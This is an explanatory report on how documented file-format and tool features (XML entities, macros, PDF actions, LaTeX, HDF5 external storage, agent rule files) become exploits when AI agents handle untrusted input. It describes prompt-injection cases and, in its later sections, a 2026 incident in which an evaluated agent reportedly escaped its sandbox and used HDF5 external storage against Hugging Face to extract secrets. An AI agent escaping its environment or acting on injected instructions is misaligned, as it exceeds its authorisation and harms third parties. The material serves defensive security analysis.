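# Documented features that become exploits when an AI agent processes untrusted input

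## How a documented feature can do harm without a bug

Many file formats, developer tools and network protocols have features that let data specify a file to read, an address to fetch or a program to run. For example, a report can pull in a table from another file, and a project's settings can specify which program opens when someone edits a note. These features work as documented and are convenient in everyday use. They become dangerous when a stranger supplies the data and the program acting on it has more authority than the stranger. The classic account of the problem dates from 1988.

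AI agents have given this kind of harm new importance. An AI agent is a language model that works towards a goal by calling tools, such as reading files or running commands. Its harness is the ordinary software around the model that carries out those calls and loads the text the model reads. Agents routinely process files that other people wrote, using the access rights of whoever runs the agent. An agent can therefore become a victim when it opens a hostile file and a feature of the file format works against it. An agent can also be the attacker, when it finds such a feature in someone else's system and uses it to get in.

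### Correct software, wrong result

A specification defines what a format, tool or protocol may contain and how software must respond. A bug is a departure from the specification, and programmers fix it by correcting the code to match. A documented feature is behaviour that a specification or manual describes and the software carries out as described. It can cause serious harm even though there is no bug to fix.

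For example, a contractor might write a report for a company in a format that allows a large table to be stored in its own file. Where the table belongs, the report gives the location of that file. Software that opens the report reads the table from that location and shows it in place. A part of a file that points to content elsewhere, on disk or on the network, is an external reference. One that names a location in the file system, as here, is a path declaration. Real formats work this way for good reasons. *EPC External Part References and HDF5 Files*, from Energistics, lets the data packages of its industry standards keep bulky data in a separate file, and requires a reference inside the package whenever they do.

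Suppose the location in the contractor's report points to a file in the company's payroll folder. When the contractor opens the report, the operating system checks the contractor's permissions and refuses access to the payroll file, so the report appears with a gap in it. The contractor then sends the same report to the company's printing service, which turns reports into PDFs for every department and can therefore read every folder. This time the operating system checks the service's permissions and allows the read, and the contractor gets back a PDF that includes the payroll table.

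An engineer looking for a bug would not find one. The file is valid, and on both occasions the reading software followed the specification and the operating system enforced its rules. The only difference was the authority of the program that opened the file. The company's vulnerability is the decision to let a program with access to everything follow the references in an outsider's file. The HDF Group's *HDF5 was the mechanism, not the vulnerability* makes the same argument about an attack that used the external storage feature of HDF5, a format for scientific data, against a company's servers. It says that the files were valid and that an update to the HDF5 library would not have helped. The distinction matters because anyone who diagnoses a bug will wait for a patch that cannot come.

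### The families of feature

Path declarations belong to a larger group of features that hand some control over a program to the author of its input.

| Family | What it is for | What the author of the data can bring about |
|---|---|---|
| Path declarations | Keeping a large table or dataset in its own file | The program reads a file at a location the author chose |
| Includes (instructions to insert another file's content at this point) | Building a long document from separate chapters | The content of another file becomes part of the document |
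| Macros (small programs or expandable definitions inside a document) and templates (documents with blanks for software to fill) | Automating repeated steps, filling in names and dates | The program carries out steps or evaluates expressions that the author wrote |
| Other external references | Showing an image or style sheet from a server | The program contacts a network address the author chose |
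| Helper settings (configuration values that name a program for another tool to run) | Choosing a favourite editor or comparison tool | The tool starts the program that the setting names |
| Instruction files | Telling an AI agent about a project's conventions | The harness puts the author's text in front of the model as guidance |

These features are all openly documented. The HDF Group lists external files in its format specification alongside ordinary parts of a dataset, such as its datatype and fill value. The documentation for Git, the version-control system that most programmers use, states that some configuration options may cause Git to run arbitrary shell commands.

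Instruction files differ from the other families of features because they have no effect until a language model reads them. In *Takedown*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025) studied eight widely used coding agents and found that all eight keep such files, called rule files, in the project folder. Anyone who can write to the folder can therefore give the model instructions directly, and seven of the eight agents loaded the text without notifying the user.

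### The compiler and the billing file

*The Confused Deputy* (Norm Hardy, 1988) describes a well-known precedent for the contractor's trick. Hardy called it a "nearly true story" from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare's compiler, the program that translates source code into a form the machine can run, let each user name a file to receive debugging output. The compiler also saved statistics on how people used the programming language to a file in its own home directory, so Tymshare's staff gave it permission to write there. The same directory held the company's billing records. A user learned the name of the billing file and gave it as the destination for the debugging output. The operating system allowed the compiler to overwrite the billing records because it had permission to write in that directory.

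Hardy considered the obvious fixes and rejected each one. The compiler could refuse to write outside the user's own directory, but people had good reasons to send output elsewhere. It could refuse to write to its home directory, but that directory had not been named when the programmers wrote the code, and somebody with proper access might want a file there. Blocking writes to the billing file alone would leave the other sensitive files exposed, and programmers would have to change the compiler every time a new one appeared. "When the code was written to produce the output it was correct!", Hardy wrote, but it became wrong when somebody added the licence.

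The same applies to documented features. A report reader can be safe on every desktop where it runs, then become unsafe years later when someone installs it, unchanged, on a server. A review of the code would find nothing. Hardy noted that even a reviewer who knew about the licence would have had to examine every situation in which the compiler wrote a file, and still would not have known what to do about them.

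Hardy attributed the problem to the compiler having authority from two sources, the user who ran it and the licence, with no way to specify which authority a particular write should use. Miller, Yee and Shapiro (2003), in *Capability Myths Demolished*, call any program that manages authority from several sources a deputy. A confused deputy is a program tricked into using its own authority on behalf of someone who lacks it. Both the compiler and the printing service are confused deputies.

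Such confusion is easy when a program has what Miller and colleagues call ambient authority, meaning authority it exercises without selecting it. They compare this to a world of doors without keys, where a door opens if the person in front of it is worthy. File permissions on Unix work this way. A program asks to open a file without presenting a credential, and the system allows or refuses the request. When the printing service asks for the payroll file, the system opens it because the service has permission, and the request doesn't record that the contractor chose the file.

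Tymshare first tried letting the compiler "switch hats", so that it could ask for a file under either the user's authority or its own. Some applications soon needed more than two authorities. Hardy preferred capabilities, references that both identify a resource and grant access to it. The contractor's report would then have to include a capability for the payroll file, which the contractor does not have, instead of just the file's location. Miller and colleagues concede that no security model stops people from writing bad programs, and that a program that tries every capability it holds until one works can be confused again. The standard file permissions of Unix and Windows rest on ambient authority, so a path declaration usually names a file without granting access to it.

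The danger arises at the trust boundary, the point where data passes from a less trusted party to a program with more authority. Opening the report at home crosses no such boundary, because the path declaration only instructs the contractor's own software. Once the report is uploaded to the printing service, it becomes untrusted input, meaning data whose author has not been given the authority of the program that reads it. The path declaration then amounts to a request made with the service's authority.

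### Agents as deputies

A language model on its own produces only text. Gertler, Novelli and Floridi (2026) argue in *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* that the model becomes an agent only inside a harness, the layer that turns its output into actions and keeps track of the task between calls. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* likewise treats a test of "an agent" as a test of the harness and the model working together.

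According to *HarnessSecurity-Bench* (2026), the harness of a coding agent first assembles the model's input from instructions, project content, session history and descriptions of the available tools. The model then plans an action, such as reading a file or running a command. The harness authorises the action and executes it or passes it on, and the result goes back to the model for the next round. Two components of the harness limit what can go wrong. A sandbox determines which actions are possible, and a permission model determines which of those need the user's approval. Gertler and colleagues stress that the two fail independently, so an agent inside an intact sandbox can still destroy files that the sandbox lets it access.

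An agent is a deputy almost by definition, since it combines its user's access with other people's text. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) lists three ways in which an agent differs from Hardy's compiler. Its decisions are probabilistic and depend on the wording of what it reads. Its authority is spread over a chain of people, programs and services. Finally, the hostile request arrives inside a document or an email, whereas the compiler's user had to type a file name into the proper field. The paper describes a case where a user asks an agent to summarise the invoices in an inbox, and one message contains text asking for a payment. The agent passes the job to a second agent that handles finance, without mentioning that the user's request was read-only. The payment service then receives a valid credential and cannot tell that a stranger's email prompted the request.

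The invoice case is an example of prompt injection, in which a model treats text in the data it reads as an instruction. The injection is direct when the attacker's text is in the user's request or the standing instructions, and indirect when it is in a web page or file the model reads while working. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a 2025 post by David C for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter's system that scores job applications. A candidate hides a sentence in a CV telling the system to approve it, and the model complies.

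The title refers to an older attack in which someone types a database command into a web form. Programmers can prevent that attack by making the database engine treat everything from the form as a value, never as a command. A language model has no such separation between instructions and data. It predicts the next token, a fragment of text, from all the text so far, whoever wrote it. David C concludes that a model is an "inherently confusable deputy" and that prompt injection may never be fully preventable. Developers can train a model to give less weight to instructions inside data, which makes an attack less likely to succeed but doesn't create a firm boundary between the two.

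### Two routes to the same harm

Now suppose a manager at the company asks an agent to summarise the contractor's report. The attack targets the agent, which runs under the manager's account and so can open the payroll folder. The payroll table can leak in two different ways.

In the software route, the report contains the path declaration described earlier. When the model requests the report, the harness opens it with the ordinary reading software, which follows the reference and fetches the payroll table before the model receives any text. In the model route, the report's format doesn't support external references. Instead, the report contains a sentence asking whoever prepares the summary to fetch the payroll table and add it. The model treats this request as part of its task and calls its file-reading tool, which works exactly as documented. *HarnessSecurity-Bench* similarly separates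 hostile material that influences the agent's decisions from hostile material that influences the harness's execution.

A better-behaved model blocks only the model route. It can notice that a report shouldn't contain instructions about payroll, and ignore them or ask the manager. In the software route, the feature acts without a decision by the model. A cautious model might leave the salaries out of its summary, which would help, but the software has already read them, and if the feature runs a program, the damage may already be complete. The model could also refuse to open reports from outsiders, but then it couldn't do the task.

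Sometimes the model doesn't decide whether to open the file, because harnesses run tools in the background to gather context. Expert Insights' *Hackers can get Claude Code, Cursor and other AI agents to hack your machine* relays a warning from Manifold Security that Git settings inside a shared folder can name a program that runs during those calls. Infosecurity Magazine's *Cursor Security Bug Allowed Repositories to Execute Commands Before Trust Verification* describes a related flaw that let a project run commands before the user had decided whether to trust it.

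*From Attack Surface to Defense Architecture* (2026) classifies escapes from a permitted folder, and similar weaknesses, as classical problems of operating systems and software. A few lines of ordinary code can check whether a path stays inside the folder and give the same answer every time. If a model does the check instead, the answer becomes probabilistic and, according to the paper, takes about ten thousand times as long.

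In the model route, the model's behavior matters, but two experiments suggest that it accounts for only part of the outcome. *Setup Complete, Now You Are Compromised* (2026) tested coding agents on projects with hostile setup instructions. In one attack, the instructions pointed to an untrusted registry, a server that supplies software components. The Opus model caught the problem in all ten runs inside Claude Code, Anthropic's harness. The same attack on the same model had the opposite outcome inside Copilot CLI, a rival harness. Claude Code has a checkpoint before it executes a command, which gives the model a chance to stop a command it has identified as suspicious, while Copilot CLI runs the command and reports afterwards. Copilot CLI did better on a variant of the attack, so the result doesn't establish which product is safer overall.

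*SkillHarm* (2026) tested attacks that used skills, which are packages of reusable instructions that an agent loads. In the OpenCode harness, the attacks succeeded less often against Claude Opus 4.7 than against GPT-5.4, so the choice of model made a difference. But in one of the two attack settings, they succeeded against Opus 4.7 far more often in OpenCode than in Claude Code, so some of the model's apparent resistance came from its harness.

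When the agent is the attacker, the victim may have no model whose judgement could help. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that an AI agent system drove an entire intrusion into the company, which hosts AI models and datasets. A technical timeline quoted in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026) shows that the agent used HDF5 external storage to make a dataset-processing service return the contents of local files. The attack took the software route, with an ordinary data loader as the confused deputy. The only model behaviour involved was that of the attacker, which ran on OpenAI's models, and this behaviour also depends on the harness. Gertler and colleagues cite preliminary OpenAI experiments in which a production harness and system prompt could reduce the tendency to compromise systems outside the task more than a hundredfold.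 They add that the figure applies only to that evaluation and is not a general measure of safety.

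## What systematic readings of document standards found

Security researchers were finding dangerous features in document standards well before AI agents existed. They read a format's specification, picked out the features that can reach a file, an address or a program, and opened test files in ordinary software to see what happened. In these studies, the attacker was a person and the victim was a desktop application or a web service. The results are relevant to attacks on agents because a harness often opens documents with the same kinds of software.

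### Entities in XML

XML is a text format for structured data, and modern office documents build on it. The XML 1.0 standard of 1998 lets an author declare entities, which are named abbreviations, at the top of a document. Wherever an entity's name appears later, the parser (the program that reads the XML) replaces it with the declared content. A law firm might declare an entity for a client's full name and write only the short form in the text.

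The content of an external entity is stored outside the document. The entity's declaration gives the content's address, which can point to a file on disk or a location on the network. The parser fetches the content and inserts it wherever the entity's name appears. A publisher can use this to assemble a book from separate chapter files.

An XML parser fetches external entities with the permissions of the program that contains it. Suppose a company's server accepts orders as XML and returns a confirmation that repeats the customer's delivery address. If a customer declares an external entity that points to a file on the server and puts that entity in the address field, the confirmation will include the file's content. The entity can also point to another machine on the company's internal network, which the server can contact but the customer can't. Even an application that returns nothing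 can leak data, because looking up a network name sends that name to a server that the attacker may control.

Entity expansion can exhaust a parser's memory without any outside file. A document can declare a three-letter word as one entity, then declare nine more, each consisting of ten copies of the one before. The last entity stands for a billion copies of the word, so a parser that expands it in full needs almost three gigabytes of memory for a file of less than a kilobyte. Limiting how deeply entities can nest doesn't solve the problem, because a document can also declare one very long entity and repeat it many times. If the entity fills half the file and the repetitions fill the other half, the expanded size grows with the square of the file's size. A cap on total memory stops both forms, but the parser has to reject the document.

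Posts to Bugtraq, a mailing list about vulnerabilities, described external entity attacks in October 2002 and entity expansion attacks that December. Developers began to address expansion widely in 2008. The defaults for external entities changed one parser at a time. libxml2, which many open-source programs use, stopped substituting them by default in 2012, and Python's built-in SAX parser stopped processing them by default in 2018. Until a parser's default changed, an application that used it was safe only if the programmer knew about the feature and turned it off. The XML standard already permitted the change, because it allows parsers that don't validate documents to skip external entities.

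Newer formats have the same flaw. YAML, for example, is a data format that lets one part of a file refer to another. In 2019 the developers of Kubernetes, a system for running software across many servers, had to deal with an expansion attack that used these references.

### Macros, templates and linked content

A macro in an office document runs with the permissions of whoever opened the document. The Concept virus, which spread through Word macros in 1995, made the danger widely known, but safeguards remained incomplete for years. According to Virus Bulletin's *OpenOffice security and viral risk* (2007), attackers could run macros in OpenOffice without triggering any warning, even in documents protected by encryption and digital signatures. Filiol and Fizaine (2009) described earlier attacks on the same software in which malicious code changed the macro security level. Malte Timmermann,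 who worked on OpenOffice at Sun Microsystems, disputed their wider findings in a long rebuttal, covered in Linux Magazine's *Sun Developer on the Security of OpenOffice*.

Linked content attracts less attention because it doesn't look like a program. A document can show an image stored on a server or take figures from another spreadsheet. It can also use a remote template, which is stored at another location so that a company can update its letterhead in one place. In each case, the document's author chooses the location and the office software fetches the content.

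In December 2012 Timo Warns asked a security mailing list whether remote file inclusion by office applications was a security issue. He gave the example of LibreOffice and OpenOffice, which embed remote content in a document during conversion and so might let someone extract confidential data. Seifried (2012) replied in *Remote file inclusion by office applications* that remote content at least lets an author track when somebody opens a file, and at worst delivers attack code. The conversion example works the same way as the contractor's report and the printing service.

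These were reports about individual features. Müller, Ising and colleagues (2020), in *Office Document Security and Privacy*, instead analysed the two main office standards as a whole: OOXML, the format of Word, Excel and PowerPoint, and ODF, the format of LibreOffice. They set implementation bugs aside and looked for legitimate features that an attacker could abuse. They sorted the resulting attacks into five classes:

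- overloading the computer that processes the document
- tracking how people use the document
- sending out personal data
- changing data on the victim's system
- running code

"Office Document Security and Privacy" tested the reference implementations, Microsoft Office and LibreOffice, and found both vulnerable to all five classes of attack. Neither vendor had completely closed off any of the five kinds of harm, though not every individual attack necessarily worked on both programs.

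One of the resulting fixes shows that a vendor can patch a feature even when the software already follows the standard. ODF includes XForms, a web standard for forms that readers fill in and submit. LibreOffice let a document specify any address as the destination, including a location on the reader's own disk, so submitting a form could overwrite a local file. The reader had to submit the form, but an attacker could design a document that made accidental submission likely. LibreOffice's *CVE-2020-12803 XForms submissions could overwrite local files* (2020) announced that version 6.4.4 would accept only web addresses. The developers had no faulty code to correct, so they removed part of the feature, including for people who had used it as intended.

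LibreOffice had made similar repairs before. Its *Security Advisories* include 2014 fixes for spreadsheet formulas that could run commands, embedded objects that could disclose files, and the execution of Microsoft Office macros. Microsoft sometimes declined to treat such behaviour as a vulnerability. In 2018 researchers at the security company Cymulate reported that an attacker could hide malicious code in Word's feature for embedding online videos. They published their findings three months after Microsoft refused to acknowledge a vulnerability, according to The Hacker News' *Unpatched MS Word Flaw Could Allow Hackers to Infect Your Computer* (2018).

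For many years, Microsoft Office showed a warning with a button that enabled macros. The decision was left to users who wanted to read the document and often had no way to judge the code. In 2022, Microsoft adopted a stricter default and began blocking macros in files from the internet without offering that button.

*Oops... Code Execution and Content Spoofing* (2022), a study of signatures in ODF, found that most office applications ran macros by default only if a trusted party had signed them, but that 12 of 18 applications could still be made to run an attacker's macros. When a signature is required, security depends on the code that checks it. This is an improvement because developers can fix a faulty check without removing macros, but the check has to be right every time.

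Restricting linked content is still largely up to administrators. Kaspersky recommends that organisations using LibreOffice disable images from external sources and block updates of linked data in spreadsheets.

### Tracing paths through the PDF standard

Much the same team then applied the approach to PDF. In *Processing Dangerous Paths*, Müller, Noss and colleagues (2021) describe the method in enough detail for others to repeat it. They began with the standard's list of 18 actions, which are operations a PDF can request from its viewer, such as jumping to a page or submitting a form. They selected the eight that give direct or indirect access to a file handle, the standard's general way of pointing to an embedded file, a local file, a web address or a network share.

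Next they worked backwards through the 1,300-page standard and found four kinds of object that can trigger one of those actions: pages, annotations, form fields and the catalogue at the root of the document. Some triggers fire automatically, for instance when the user opens, prints or closes the file. If a viewer didn't explicitly block a route from a trigger through an action to a file handle, the team called that route a "dangerous path". They also looked for structures that could refer to themselves and trap a viewer in an endless loop.

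The researchers produced 209 test files and opened each one by hand in 28 applications with default settings. With one labelled exception, they counted an attack as successful only if the victim had to do nothing more than open the file, so an attack that triggered a confirmation prompt did not count. Even so, 26 of the 28 applications were vulnerable to at least one attack.

| What a malicious PDF could do without asking | Vulnerable applications |
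|---|---|
| Contact the attacker's server | 17 of 28 |
| Leak a scrambled form of the user's Windows password | 12 of the 18 Windows applications |
| Send what the user typed into a form to the attacker | 11 of 28 |
| Run a program | 6 of 28 |
| Read arbitrary local files and send them out | 3 of 28 |
| Write files to disk | 2 of 28 |

Of the 28 applications, 26 were vulnerable to at least one attack, but the most severe attacks worked in the fewest applications. Many of the 26 were vulnerable only to milder attacks, such as freezing the viewer. One of these used a compressed 578-byte file that expanded to ten gigabytes of data and exhausted memory in 20 applications. On Windows and on Linux with the Gnome desktop, opening the folder that contained the file was enough to trigger the attack, because the file manager tried to generate a preview. A harness that reads files in the background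 could expose an agent in the same way.

Reading the whole standard can reveal attacks that a fix for one reported attack misses. In 2018 Foxit, a maker of PDF software, fixed a published attack that leaked Windows credentials through one particular action. Müller and colleagues found four other techniques in the standard that still leaked the credentials. Apple's Safari and Microsoft's Edge did much better by blocking every dangerous path except an ordinary web link, which the reader has to click.

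To see how many documents such strictness would affect, the team examined 294,586 PDFs from the public web. Only 0.18 per cent contained the action that launches a program, and VirusTotal, a malware-scanning service, classified none of those files as malicious. The action that submits a form appeared in 0.02 per cent, and the action that imports form data appeared in none. Web links appeared in almost 16 per cent. The researchers concluded that viewers should drop the dangerous features or at least turn them off by default. The numbers support this for public documents, although companies may use forms more in files they never publish.

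The disclosures led to eleven CVEs, entries in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities. The team also wanted the dangerous features removed from the standard, or advice for programmers added to it, because every new viewer that implements the text as written can reintroduce the problem. Müller's thesis, *On Security in the Digital Office*, extended the analysis to PostScript, a printing language from the early 1980s that almost every laser printer still supports.

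### LaTeX, a format made only of text

Scientists write papers in LaTeX as plain text, which a program called TeX compiles into finished pages. TeX can include other files, which helps in assembling long documents, and its macro language can express any computation. Its macros can also read and write files, yet some advocates of TeX listed the absence of macro viruses as an advantage over Word. *Are Text-Only Data Formats Safe?* (Checkoway, Shacham and Rescorla, 2010) showed how a stranger's document could exploit these features.

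On a personal computer, a LaTeX document runs with the permissions of the user who compiles it. MiKTeX, then the most common version of TeX for Windows, did not itself limit where a document could write. The researchers built a virus for it that spread to the user's other LaTeX documents after the user compiled one infected file and later logged in. Unix versions typically confined writing to the working folder and its subfolders, but by default they let a document read any file that the user could read.

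The malicious code can also be in a bibliography or a package, which is a file of shared macros that control layout. Authors routinely download both, and most never look inside them. If a conference's formatting package contained malicious code, it could affect everyone who submits a paper.

Checkoway and colleagues tested 13 web-based previewers, sites that compile LaTeX typed in by visitors and return the result. The LaTeX runs with the server's permissions, so the returned page can include the contents of the server's files. Most of the attacks succeeded. To avoid doing damage, the researchers read only files with no security value and did not try to write any.

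Several operators had already tried to filter out dangerous commands, with little success. TeX lets a document change how its commands are written, so a filter that searches for forbidden words can miss them. The list of commands to forbid is also long and grows with every package the site supports. Two previewers resisted attacks by other means. MathTran ran a rewritten version of TeX that accepted only typesetting commands. ScribTeX combined a restrictive configuration setting with isolation by the operating system, so a document could not reach sensitive files even if it issued the right command. When the researchers disclosed their findings, the operators responded positively, and some changed their security policy or shut down their previewer.

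### How long the old defaults lasted

The dates below mix formal standards with products, because macros and LaTeX never had a standard in the sense that XML does.

| Feature | Standardised or introduced | Danger published | Default changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| XML external entities | 1998, in XML 1.0 | October 2002 | 2012 in libxml2; 2018 in Python's SAX parser |
| XML entity expansion | 1998, in XML 1.0 | December 2002 | Widely addressed from 2008 |
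| Office macros | 1993, when Microsoft added its current macro language to Excel | 1995, with the Concept virus | 2022, for internet files in Microsoft Office |
| LaTeX, writing files | 1980s, in TeX | 1994, in a master's thesis by Keith McMillan that described a TeX virus | Typically limited to the working folder on Unix by 2010; no limit in MiKTeX at that date |
| LaTeX, reading files | 1980s, in TeX | 2010, by Checkoway and colleagues | Still unrestricted by default in 2010 |

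External entities stayed on by default in one parser for ten years after the danger was published, and in the other for sixteen. For macros, the default changed after 27 years. Publishing a danger didn't lead to a quick change of default, even when the attack was simple and the feature was optional.

The intervals don't measure how long people were exposed. Administrators could turn macros off long before 2022, and Office warned users in the meantime. Programmers who knew about external entities could disable them in their own applications. Exposure could also last longer than the interval, since a new default doesn't protect software that nobody updates or an application that deliberately turns the feature back on. Nor can the table be used to estimate the typical delay. These three cases became famous partly because the problem lasted so long, and a format whose developers fixed a dangerous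 default within months would be much less likely to be studied.

### What a standard permits and what a deployment exposes

Software may not implement every feature that looks exploitable in a standard. External streams, which let a PDF take content from another file, are part of the PDF standard, but only two of the 28 applications supported them. Many of the safer viewers on macOS and Linux did well because they lacked features. In *Beyond the Editing Canvas*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) had a language model search the OOXML standard for a different kind of problem. Testing and removing duplicates reduced 639 candidates to 21 confirmed mechanisms.

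Software also does things that no standard describes. The Open XML standard doesn't cover macros, so a researcher who read only the standard would miss the best-known danger in office files. *OpenDocument and Open XML security (OpenOffice.org and MS Office 2007)* points out that antivirus programs and content filters must also handle the unspecified proprietary features. Similarly, Müller and colleagues found many JavaScript functions in PDF viewers that Adobe's documentation doesn't mention.

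A standard doesn't specify which program will open a file or what else that program can reach. The PDF study covered desktop applications and browsers. The researchers expected some attacks to work on printers and on websites that generate previews, but they didn't test either. The LaTeX study examined live services, whose exposure depended on how each operator had set up the server. ScribTeX compiled full LaTeX documents as its rivals did, but isolation around the compiler protected its files. Readers of the HDF5 specification could learn that a dataset may keep its data in external files, but not that a server at Hugging Face would follow such a reference for a stranger.

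## The HDF5 format and the July 2026 Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 an AI agent attacked an ordinary data-processing service at Hugging Face and obtained secrets from the company's servers through a feature that had been part of the HDF5 format since 1998. Hugging Face, OpenAI and the maintainers of HDF5 have published accounts of the incident, which makes it the best-documented case of an agent using a documented feature against someone else's system.

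### HDF5 and external raw storage

HDF5 is a file format for large collections of scientific data. It stores arrays of numbers, called datasets, in groups that work much like folders. Each dataset has a description of its size and data type, so a program can interpret the numbers without further instructions. Climate researchers use HDF5 through the netCDF-4 format, and NASA has an HDF5-based format for Earth observations. Machine-learning software also uses HDF5, because a trained model consists largely of arrays of numbers.

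An HDF5 file usually contains both a dataset's numbers and its description. With external raw storage, the description lists other files instead, and the HDF5 library reads the numbers from those files. For example, if an instrument has already written a huge recording to disk, a laboratory can create a small HDF5 file that points to it. Analysis software can then open the recording as a dataset without the data being copied.

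The HDF Group, which maintains the format, traces the feature to HDF5 1.0.0, released in November 1998. The library includes a function for using it.

Raw data has no structure of its own, so the external file doesn't have to be an HDF5 file. The library returns whatever bytes it finds there as the dataset's values. If the declared path points to a text file of passwords, a program that reads the dataset receives the passwords as data.

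The HDF5 library has no permissions of its own, so it can open whatever the program using it can open. The HDF Group says the feature was meant for trusted scientific work and now also operates in public services that accept uploads from anyone. Heber (2026), the group's executive director, says an HDF5 file is not always self-contained.

### How the agent read Hugging Face's files

According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, the company was running ExploitGym, a test of whether agents can find and exploit software vulnerabilities, when some of the agents escaped their isolated environment and inferred that Hugging Face might host the test's solutions. On 11 July, one of them published a dataset on Hugging Face that used external raw storage. The HDF Group breaks down what followed into five steps:

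1. An untrusted party, in this case the agent, controlled an HDF5 file.
2. Hugging Face's dataset-processing service opened the file.
3. The file gave the location of its data as local files on the machine that was processing it.
4. The HDF5 library read those files with the service's permissions.
5. The service returned the contents to the agent.

The service opened the file as part of its normal operation. Hugging Face's servers process uploads so that anyone can request the first rows of a dataset through a public interface. The agent's file was valid, so the service had no malformed input to reject.

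In one of the local files, Linux lists a running program's environment variables, which are settings the program receives when it starts. Operators often use them to pass passwords and access tokens to a program. Hugging Face confirmed, in a summary quoted by Schneier on Security, that the agent obtained secrets and tokens this way, along with the source code of the program processing the dataset.

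The sequence matches the contractor's report and the printing service almost exactly, with the secrets of Hugging Face's service in place of the payroll table. The last step turned an improper read into exfiltration. A service that opened the file without displaying the result would have exposed much less. Hugging Face's service was built to display the contents of datasets, so it returned the secrets as dataset rows in its normal output, and the agent needed no hidden channel to get them out.

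OpenAI states that the agent ran no operating-system commands in this attack. Agents in separate evaluations then reproduced the technique, so the result did not depend on lucky timing. Code execution came from a separate template injection, in which the same data loader evaluated an expression that an agent had placed in a dataset's configuration.

OpenAI also reports a different use of HDF5 on the same day. An agent triggered an ordinary bug, a heap over-read, in which a program reads past the end of the memory set aside for some data and returns part of the adjacent memory. The HDF Group, objecting to a conference presentation that referred to an "HDF5 vulnerability", wrote that there had been no HDF5 memory-safety error. That is true of the external storage attack. OpenAI says the over-read occurred in one of Hugging Face's production workers but does not say whether the faulty code was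 in the HDF5 library or in software around it. If it was in the library, the HDF Group's statement does not hold for the whole incident.

### How the diagnosis changed

In its first disclosure, on 16 July, Hugging Face attributed the incident to two "code-execution paths" in its dataset processing: the template injection and a dataset loader that ran remote code. The disclosure did not mention HDF5. The company later released a technical timeline, which Willison (2026), in *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion*, described as newly published on 28 July. The timeline still included the template injection but listed the HDF5 file read, instead of the dataset loader, as the other entry point.

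The correction matters to anyone who runs a similar service, because a team that believes strangers ran code will look for places where its software can run code and close them. Even after those fixes, the service could still follow external references to its own secrets.

Hugging Face fixed the problem by changing how its dataset-processing software handles external references. The HDF5 library, as Heber stresses, stayed as it was.

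The evidence for this sequence of events is strong because two parties with different records describe it. Hugging Face recovered about 17,600 of the attacker's actions from logs on an outside machine the agents had used as a base, and matched them with logs from its own platform. OpenAI investigated using records from its evaluations. The HDF Group contributes knowledge of the format but takes the events from Hugging Face's timeline, so it does not independently confirm them.

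This one incident shows that the attack works against a large public service during normal operation, but not how many other services open strangers' HDF5 files and have access to something worth stealing.

### The audit of 31 August

Seven weeks after the file read, *HDF5 Audit Report* (Heber and Pourmal, 2026) included Hugging Face as a case study in a 219-page assessment of HDF5 and the software that depends on it. The report covered the format, the core library and its command-line tools, plugins, interfaces for other programming languages, applications, the supply chain, independent implementations of the format, and the long-term readability of archives. It did not assess Hugging Face's products as a whole.

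Heber and Pourmal describe their audit as a documented technical examination, not a penetration test or a complete review of the source code. They read specifications, selected source code, vulnerability records, developers' discussions and incident reports published up to 27 August. For each failure, they tried to find the earliest point where a check or a limit on authority broke down. Except where noted in a finding, they did not reproduce the problem themselves.

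They rated specific scenarios and declined to rate HDF5 as a technology. Each rating combines a scenario's impact with its exposure, meaning how readily and commonly it arises under the stated conditions. From lowest to highest, the impact levels are limited, material, serious and severe, and the exposure levels are exceptional, constrained, broad and routine.

Five of the findings concern applications that use HDF5. Three involve Keras, a library for building neural networks, and one involves TensorFlow, a machine-learning framework that can work with Keras.

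| What the application did | Impact | Exposure | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face's service followed external storage references and returned local files | Serious | Routine | Critical |
| Keras followed external references while loading a model | Serious | Broad | High |
| Keras ran code stored in an older type of model file, even with its safe mode on | Serious | Constrained | High |
| TensorFlow loaded HDF5 plugins from an unsecured location, where another local user could plant one | Serious | Constrained | High |
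| Keras reserved memory for an array of whatever size the file declared | Material | Broad | Moderate |

The first two rows involve the same HDF5 feature and the same level of impact. They differ in exposure, because Hugging Face's service processed uploads automatically, while the attack on Keras needs someone to load the attacker's model.

Only one of the audit's fourteen formal findings is rated Critical. That rating applies to the Hugging Face service as it was at the time of the incident, and to any equivalent service that still follows such references. Heber and Pourmal want operators to contain an equivalent service within 24 hours of identifying it. They list no comparably urgent action for The HDF Group.

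They call the root cause "trust-boundary confusion", meaning that HDF5 is treated as inert data. An HDF5 file can influence how much memory a program reserves, which other files it opens, which plugins it loads and which objects it reconstructs. A developer who thinks of the file as a passive table of numbers will not decide which of these effects to allow from an untrusted file, so the program will allow them all.

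This explanation fits all five rows of the table, although the failures look different in code. The grouping is Heber and Pourmal's own. They note that two other models from the same HDF5 security programme use a similar category, but warn that this is internal consistency, not independent validation.

The authors also have ties to HDF5. Heber leads the organisation that maintains it, and the audit assigns the most urgent work to other people. However, readers do not have to trust him to accept the audit's central claim, because the specification is public and Hugging Face stopped the leak by changing its own software. The authors also criticise the core library, giving a provisional High rating to memory errors caused by malformed files and finding that the library has repeatedly failed to check sizes, counts and other values from a file before using them.

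The authors' position matters more in deciding how much responsibility belongs to the designers of a feature that is on by default. If a library follows external references by default, every service that accepts uploads has to discover the feature and deal with it separately. The HDF Group concedes this in part, accepting that "working as designed" does not remove its responsibility, and it is developing a way to deny such access by default where appropriate.

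Neither the incident nor the audit can show how common the problem is. Heber and Pourmal deliberately chose cases in which programs read untrusted input or held broad authority, and they caution against treating their counts as a measure of prevalence. The audit's Keras and TensorFlow cases are enough to show that the same type of mistake has occurred in several widely used programs.

The audit makes 43 recommendations, all still proposals when it was published, and its summary states that "no proposed mitigation is shown adopted or effective". Hugging Face says that its software no longer wrongly processes external references, but the audit found too little public evidence to judge how well the change works and gave the repaired service no rating.

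### Three repairs to Keras

The danger of external storage was publicly known five months before the incident. Keras stores a model's weights, the numbers it learned during training, in HDF5 files, and people often download models made by strangers. The vulnerability records describe an attacker who makes a malicious model and a victim who loads it, with no AI agent in either role.

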